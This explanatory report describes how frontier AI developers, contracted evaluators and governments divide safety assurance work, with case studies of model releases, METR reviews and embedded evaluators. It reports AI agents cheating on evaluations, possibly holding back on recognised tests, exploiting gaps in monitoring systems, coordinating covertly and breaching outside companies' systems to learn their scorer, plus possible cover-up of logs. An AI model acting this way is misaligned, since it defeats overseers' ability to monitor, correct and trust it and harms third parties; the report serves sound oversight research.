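# How frontier AI developers combine in-house, contracted and government assurance

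## Who checks a frontier AI developer, and what does each checker supply?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make claims about the safety of these models, for example that a model will not help an amateur make a weapon or that thieves could not easily copy it. Assurance is the work that gives someone justified confidence in such a claim. In late 2026 three kinds of party do this work: the developer's own employees, outside organisations that test or review under an agreement with the developer, and governments. No settled rules divide the work among them. On 29 September 2026 executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Evaluators told NPR that no standards governed how they work with the companies or what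 their reports must contain (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Definitions of a frontier developer vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines one by performance, as a company that trains or significantly extends a model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a transparency statute, uses computing power instead. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

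An evaluation measures something about a model, usually by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses. Red-teaming is a form of evaluation in which the tester tries to make the system or one of its safeguards fail. An audit is broader and more formal. A qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets some standard. Developers also write up their own findings. A system card describes the properties and risks of one release, while a risk report presents the company's argument and evidence about how much danger its models pose. Outsiders can then review the risk report. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, including whether the evidence was adequate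 to support the claims.

Testing a model and auditing a company are different jobs, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. A test might show that a model answers virology questions poorly. An auditor would want to know whether the company tested the same version that it released, who decided that the score was low enough, and who inside the company can copy the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole from one component, and they point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The California statute reflects the same concern by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of models, by default every three months.

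### The three kinds of checker

In-house staff know the most about a model and learn it first. They can test the model while it is still in training, ask the engineer who built a safeguard how it works, and test again after a fix. But people who build a system do not always foresee what outsiders will do with it. Brundage and colleagues also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time.

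Contracted evaluators bring specialist knowledge and methods that the developer may lack. Besides METR, they include SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, and Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. A few now work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Most work from outside, with little time. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had.

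The developer also chooses its evaluators and usually has a say in what they publish. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, described a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This restriction matters more when more of the evidence is confidential, and sometimes most of it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly states METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. Readers of the assessment therefore rely much more on METR's judgement than on its data.

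Governments both test models and make laws that developers must follow. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release, by agreement with the developers. Both the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), so government testers do not necessarily get more time than private ones. Through legislation, governments can demand things that no contract partner could. California's statute took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering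 it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California can obtain this information, but it exempts these incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals of the incidents, starting in 2027. The statute also does not require anyone to hire an outside evaluator. It requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and on a plain reading a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

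| | In-house staff | Contracted evaluators | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Deepest | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Test results, plus whatever the law makes companies report |
| Speed | Can test during training and after every fix | Often a few days before release | Often a few days for tests; 15 days for most incident reports in California |
| Independence | Low: the developer employs them | Partial: the developer chooses them | High towards the developer, but open to political pressure |
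| Power to compel | None over management | None beyond the contract | Real, where a statute grants it |
| Power to publish | With the employer's consent | Set by contract, often subject to redaction | Limited by confidentiality rules |

The entries describe typical cases, and the variation within a column can be larger than the difference between columns. A government institute that has four days and only a chat interface learns far less about a model than a private evaluator who has spent months reading the company's internal documents.

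### Levels of access

An outsider's findings depend first on how much access the developer gives. The lowest level is access to the public model, the same product that every customer uses. Charnock and colleagues list the problems with testing only at this level. The product's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, query limits can leave the tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result, and anything dangerous the tester finds is already on the market.

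The next level is the model with its safeguards off. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and they often add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content. When a model refuses, a tester cannot tell whether it could have answered, which matters if somebody later bypasses the refusal or steals the model. So the developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, and switch off the classifiers.

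Even then, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, so specialists still call this black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the terms. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers set by training), and lets the tester train the model further to see whether a little extra training brings out a hidden ability. Charnock and colleagues treat seeing the model's written reasoning as compatible with black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. An evaluator who reports "black-box testing" may therefore have read that reasoning or may not have.

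The next kind of access is to internal documents and staff, which requires no deeper access to the model. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave it existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Evidence like this lets an outsider see how the company ran its own tests and where the gaps are, so the work starts to become an audit of the company as well as a test of the model.

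Training records are the hardest to obtain. They include logs of how the company used its computing power, records of individual training runs, and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. An auditor needs them to check whether the company has shown everything, which the other levels cannot establish. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. A developer could allow unlimited testing of one model and never mention another. But a training run uses a great deal of computing power, so an auditor who compares the declared runs with the logs has some chance of noticing an undeclared one. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold these records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

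In practice, developers do not grant these levels of access in order, and an evaluator may have extensive documents but little access to the model, or the reverse. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to provide "appropriate" access but does not define it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three packages. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information, the middle one grey-box access with substantial information, and the highest white-box access with comprehensive information. Each increase in access brings risks and work for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size, an evaluator who serves several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and staff have to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts, can likely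 contain these risks.

### Information and credibility

Assurance gives a developer information it can use to find and fix problems, and credibility with people who cannot check for themselves, such as customers, insurers, legislators and the public. Brundage and colleagues make much the same distinction. Their two main reasons for auditing frontier developers are better safety outcomes and more confident investment and deployment, and they add that these goals usually call for similar practices but sometimes for different ones.

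Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Its own biologists put 300 hard questions to the version without safeguards, and 20 of the answers worry them. They tell the engineers, who remove some material from the training data and retrain the model. The second round of questions produces two worrying answers, and the third produces none. This process works very well for finding and fixing a problem, and it requires nobody outside the company.

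The company then publishes the sentence, "Our tests found that the model gives a novice no meaningful help." An insurer would read the same sentence if the 300 questions had been easy, or if the company had stopped after the first round and decided that 20 bad answers were tolerable. Suppose the insurer believes that 80 of every 100 models like this one are safe. If a developer would publish the sentence in all 100 cases, the insurer learns nothing from it, and the estimate stays at 80%. Now suppose that an outside evaluator signs the sentence, and would do so for all 80 safe models but only 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. A signed model is then safe in 80 cases out of 82, or about 98%. The biologists may be just as honest as the evaluator and more skilled, but the insurer cannot tell whether their sentence is honest or merely convenient for the company.

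An evaluator needs enough time as well as honesty to reach the 98%. An honest evaluator with so little time that it misses half of the dangerous models would sign for 10 of the 20, so only 80 of the 90 models it signed for, about 89%, would be safe. Publication rights also matter. If the developer can block an unfavourable report but cannot alter a favourable one, a signed report keeps its value, but outsiders don't learn the bad news because they can't distinguish a company that buried a report from one that never commissioned one. If the developer can also edit the wording, even favourable reports become less reliable evidence.

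A developer's own statements carry some weight, because California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should deter some of them from publishing claims they know are untrue. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so it deters lying more than honest overconfidence. Outside checkers supply information as well as credibility. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the UK and US government institutes identified safety issues that developers addressed before release.

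The same tester can therefore serve both purposes, but each calls for different qualities. A developer trying to find its own faults would want a tester it can tell everything without worrying about leaks, while one trying to persuade a sceptical insurer needs a tester it cannot silence. Using several checkers at once is one way to get both. Economists call it plural sourcing when a firm obtains the same input from inside and outside at the same time. This arrangement is expensive and may not be stable. Developers could bring the work back in-house once public attention fades, legislators could make outside audits compulsory, as they did for company accounts, or a government agency could take over the testing itself. The central question here is whether developers will keep mixing the three kinds of checker or settle on one.

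## What do developers test themselves, and what do they contract out?

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders tend to get involved late in development or after release. Some test a nearly finished model, while others judge whether the evidence in a report the company has already written supports its conclusions.

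### One release, step by step

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. The same day, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has separate chapters on internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls on staff use of the model inside the company before its release in September. Before employees could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developers did not intend, and then go through a period of restricted use. A monitoring system watched all work in which the model used tools, and it could page a person to stop the work. OpenAI also automated much of its red-teaming. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote prompts meant to trick the new model, and half the prompts in the tests against known attacks came from an attacker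 that was not used in training. Without those prompts, a good score might only have meant that the model had learned to resist the attacker it was trained against.

OpenAI then had to rate the new model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High level and a Critical level above it. According to the card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two. OpenAI had never before released a model rated High for self-improvement.

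Outsiders worked on the first two areas. SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested biology, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities, tested cybersecurity. For self-improvement, thezvi lists five tests, and at least two of them depend on material from inside OpenAI. In one, the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to work out what went wrong. In another, it has to write a faster program for an OpenAI chip. An outside evaluator could not run either test without seeing some of the company's research, which is probably part of the reason OpenAI does this work itself.

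The outside biology testing is unusually well documented. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators got access on Monday 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings that Friday. They received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the release. They had 15 weekdays in total, more than the four SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra but fewer than the 20 in the AEF-1 standard.

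OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get, another had its biological classifiers turned off, and a "railfree" version had no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

One of SecureBio's tests asks a model for help in getting past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused every such request even with the classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. The versions with production safeguards blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the difference. But attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers, which leaves only the model's own refusals. After SecureBio reported the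 problem, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

Contracted testing worked about as well here as one could hope. SecureBio could find the fault only because OpenAI had given it a version without classifiers, and could confirm the repair only because there was time to test again. UK AISI could not properly test the final version of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's statement that it had addressed a problem with the safeguards, and that its own campaigns with external red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

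The outside results on GPT-6.2 Astra also differed. Sequitur found large improvements in biology. SecureBio's results were mixed. The model scored about 61% on a virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6% and roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology. In cybersecurity, UK AISI placed the model at the frontier, whereas Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and held back. That is possible, but the results could also differ simply because the tests used different questions.

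OpenAI decides for itself which results count. The contents list of the OpenAI card separates evaluations "used to assess" each threshold from "additional informational assessments". The section numbers thezvi gives appear to place the work of SecureBio and Sequitur under the second heading. If so, the outside biology results informed OpenAI's judgement but were not part of the formal test for the threshold.

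Readers also had to wait about two weeks after the launch for the outside testers' own accounts. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December and SecureBio's public summary on 2 December.

### The launch decision and the frameworks

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company turns test results into a decision. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews both and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

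In this account, OpenAI employees are responsible for every required step. OpenAI thanks external experts for their insights and says it will keep doing expert-led "deep dives", but it describes no point at which an outsider must review the evidence or agree to a release. OpenAI's use of SecureBio, Sequitur and Irregular therefore appears to be voluntary.

Outside review would matter most where a company can relax its own rules. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI would be making these checks itself, while under competitive pressure to find that it could proceed.

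Anthropic also makes the formal determinations itself, under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that the model remains far from replacing the company's research staff, and adds that external testing was consistent with this. The card's summary does not present that testing as a condition for release. For the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, the card relies on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

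Regular use of outside testers doesn't prove that a company has committed to keep using them. An outside tester may appear in one model card after another because a policy requires it, or because the company has so far found it useful. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies until the company wants to stop, so it is hard to say how much of the outside testing at Anthropic or Google DeepMind is an obligation under their frameworks. California's statute doesn't settle the question, since it requires only disclosure on this point.

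### How the companies compare

The table covers the arrangements on record. "Not established" marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean that a company excludes all outsiders.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house work | Threshold tests, automated red-teaming, alignment tests before internal use; Safety Advisory Group reviews the results | Threshold tests and alignment assessments; Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews risk reports | Automated tests; manual red-teaming by specialist teams | Not established |
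| Named outside testers | SecureBio, Sequitur Research, Irregular, UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | METR, UK AISI, Apollo Research, Andon Labs, Irregular | Not established | Not established |
| Areas given to outsiders | Biology, cybersecurity, alignment, monitorability, hidden instructions in content | AI research ability, alignment, cybersecurity, review of sabotage reports | Not established | Not established |
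| Time and access | SecureBio: four business days with GPT-6 Astra, 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, including versions without safeguards | UK AISI and Apollo: under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5; METR: three weeks with the Opus 4.6 report, unredacted | Not established | Not established |
| Who decides on release | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | Anthropic; exact procedure not established | Not established | Not established |

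OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has two sections for UK AISI, one on alignment and one on monitorability, which is how well people or software can detect bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning. It also has a section on alignment for Apollo Research. Anthropic similarly included UK AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs in the alignment chapter of its Claude Opus 4.6 card. The two companies seem to differ on outside testing of a model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic cites METR's external testing of this ability in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while the tests that thezvi describes for GPT-6.2 Astra are OpenAI's own.

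Outsiders can also test a model without the developer's help. Gray Swan, a startup that builds automated red-teaming tools, runs public tests that include xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that, on 25 scenarios in which a model could get a high score without doing the task, Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions. The results are evidence about the models, but not about what testing xAI or Google commissions. Gray Swan had also worked with OpenAI, one of the companies it ranked, on tests of GPT-6 Astra.

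The table does not rank companies by safety. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, point out that companies often test different things, and may use different versions or settings even when they report the same benchmark. The number of named testers also doesn't show how much they tested, since a company with six might have given each a trivial task.

Outside evaluators are not always harsher than developers. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level, which implies that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found meaningful risk to real systems, but the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, though OpenAI's sounds more alarming.

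### Reports that the company writes and an outsider reviews

Some of the most important claims in a safety case are about how the company trained the model and how it monitors the model afterwards. Test questions cannot settle these claims, so Anthropic and METR have tried an arrangement in which Anthropic writes the full argument and METR looks for flaws in it.

The first attempt concerned sabotage risk, roughly the danger that a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It considered nine ways a catastrophe could come about, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and explained why each was unlikely. METR then assessed Anthropic's case in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

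METR received the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its assessment. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability and make the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic answered every item, but METR could not publish the answers.

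Anthropic had to correct one of those answers. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training penalises the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's staff had missed this the first time, and an evaluator with access only to the finished model would have struggled to discover it.

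METR had much less success checking the answers independently. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses and compare the two accounts, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That person's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but one volunteer is weak evidence about a large company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

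METR compared the public and private versions and judged the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had removed technical details, such as how it filters training data, and had marked where it made each cut. METR still asked for a public summary of the withheld evidence on how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, because its own conclusion relied on that evidence. Anthropic added some of this to the final report.

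METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason about bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response, so it understates how much METR originally found wrong.

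The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6 and was faster and more critical than the first. METR received the draft on 11 February 2026, asked for more information on over two dozen points, and submitted its updated review to Anthropic for publication checks on 4 March.

Anthropic made five redactions this time. It gave intellectual property as the reason for four, and METR agreed with that label but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, which METR would have labelled "public safety and operational security". METR thought some of the information in one passage could have been made public with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

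METR again agreed with the headline claim that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several of the supporting arguments were weak. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had first answered differently. Three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and it doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

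The other major disagreement was about tests that a model can recognise as tests. If Opus 4.6 could tell that a scenario was artificial, its good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognised tests and how that changed its behaviour. In its own measurements of how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for Opus 4.5, though it warned that the set-up and the checks for cheating had differed between the two. METR marked itself "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

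A reviewer can also point out what the company left out. METR argued that Anthropic should have listed among its assumptions that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. If that assumption were false, the case against sabotage at other AI developers would be much weaker. This correction is useful, but the method is limited because Anthropic chose the subject and wrote the argument, and METR worked within that frame. Neither review covered, for example, whether Claude could help somebody make a biological weapon.

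METR finished its review after Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks, so the review could not have delayed the release. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because those weeks had passed without a major incident. Using that evidence was sensible, but it would not have been available before launch. The review is more useful for improving Anthropic's risk report on the next model than for checking the current one.

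Anthropic also kept a general right to veto publication of the second review. In the pilot, it had an informal understanding with METR that it would check only for confidential material. Anthropic didn't use the veto. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training, and it hopes future agreements will allow only redactions. Anthropic did let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This permission was valuable because people could have asked about the review if Anthropic had blocked its publication.

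### When a test reaches a real company

Contracting out a test can also create a hazard that neither party fully controls. In a cyber evaluation, a model attacks practice targets, and somebody has to make sure that it cannot reach real ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* recounts two sets of incidents in 2026 in which this safeguard failed. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its past cybersecurity runs and found that Claude had got into the live systems of three organisations in three incidents, the earliest from April.

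Anthropic traced its incidents to a misconfigured environment, saying that a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, had left the test systems with live internet access. This explanation comes from one of the two organisations involved, so it is not an independent finding of fault. It does fit a common problem with divided work, in which each side assumes the other has taken care of something. An employee who runs a test on the company's own machines can check the connection directly, but an agreement with a contractor has to specify who isolates the system, who verifies this before the first run, and who watches for trouble.

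Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate, but developers now run so many of these tests that even a low rate produces victims. The delay is also worrying, because the first incident happened months before Anthropic found it, and Anthropic only looked for such incidents after the breach at Hugging Face.

Most of the recorded changes after the incidents were to OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face breach it imposed strict controls on training and evaluations. Soon afterwards it concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical cyber level, so it encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. Irregular stayed in the market after the incidents. It published its own assessment of GPT-6 Astra, and by November OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra included Irregular's results.

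## How do evaluators placed inside a company work, and what may they publish?

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step of his plan, set out in an essay of 12 September 2026, was to place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI promised to do the same but had not presented a plan by 19 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The public evidence about embedding therefore comes mostly from Anthropic's scheme and from a few shorter exercises at both companies.

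The case for embedding evaluators is that much of what matters happens before there is a finished model to test. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators with an employee's access can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to the people who make them. If a team drops a planned safety test because it is running late, someone who reads the team's documents might notice, but a tester who receives the model a week before launch has no way of knowing. Without common standards, each company and evaluator has to negotiate terms, which have varied a great deal.

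### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third also get access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

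METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

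METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (how their internal parts fit together). Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Clubic reports, however, that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question depends on them. Binding agreements cover the METR team, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

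Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. In the Opus 4.6 review earlier in the year, Anthropic held a general veto. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations.

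How much the redactions matter depends on what the narrow categories are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, lists customer data, legally privileged information and architecture. METR mostly cannot see these, so readers would lose little if they were redacted. But if the categories also include compute and training information, which Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish, the company could remove much of the evidence on how fast its models are improving.

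The lower tiers also do not fit well with Anthropic's own list of what evaluators need: expertise, independence, deep access and the freedom to publish. First-tier evaluators, by design, lack the freedom to publish. The independence of Accenture, another of the scheme's partners, is open to question because Anthropic is paying it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. So far, only the METR arrangement comes close to meeting all four requirements.

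Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents. A small team that has to read training records, incident reports and test results while designing its own evaluations will leave some of them unread. Krell still said he would rather have the arrangement than not. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic in the same article, calling the scheme the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Given Krell's objection, METR could usefully publish a list of what it had access to but did not have time to examine.

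### Two researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, each placed one researcher at the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their test of the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents for signs of acting against the company's intentions. The researchers wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and to find out whether an agent could disable or evade it.

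The evaluators could read OpenAI's codebase, internal documentation and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. An outsider without the code would have had little hope of judging the monitors' coverage, because that depends on activity that never reaches them.

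The terms were tighter than those Anthropic later gave METR. According to Reuters, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was released publicly ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose these redactions but said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

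The last restriction matters because readers may mistake an incomplete report for a complete one if the evaluator cannot reveal a gap. When a gap is marked, readers know to be careful about the conclusions around it. Here the two organisations at least disclosed the restriction itself, so readers know that the summary may be missing something, though not what.

OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They had also examined the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the exercise about the monitoring OpenAI had in early summer, but less about what it had when the summary was published.

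The pilot resembled one METR had carried out at Anthropic in the spring. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities. According to METR (2026), none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report. Anthropic received METR's full 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff could read even a redacted version. Secrecy is easier to defend for this work than for most, because a detailed list of ways around a monitor would help attackers and possibly the monitored agents. Both exercises mainly helped the company involved find faults, and gave outsiders little they could check.

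### Four companies in one report

METR also tried a format that covered more companies in less depth. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR concluded that agents at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. In a rogue deployment, agents run without the company's knowledge or permission, in pursuit of their own goals.

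METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public one. According to METR posts collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control. METR also stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement places very little burden on the companies and helps readers a great deal. Once one report includes it, readers can also ask why a later report does not.

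Covering several companies can also reassure those considering whether to take part. A company that appears alone in a critical report may worry that readers will think it worse than rivals that allowed no inspection. If four take part and the main finding applies to all of them, none is singled out for having agreed. The drawback is less depth, since a month divided among four companies leaves less time to question each one.

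### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

Investigating an incident differs from other evaluation work because the investigator has to establish what already happened. On 28 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a proposal on which questions outside investigators of such events should answer, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. On 26 August, METR published a brief investigation of the breach, covering the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Redwood and OpenAI also published reports.

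METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Restricting access to the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to find out how they will be graded.

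This kind of inquiry depends on the developer's records, so the completeness problem applies here too. The agents could make the problem worse. In an October post, METR warned that AI systems may start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system. Someone already inside the company is more likely than an investigator who arrives after the event to know which logs should exist.

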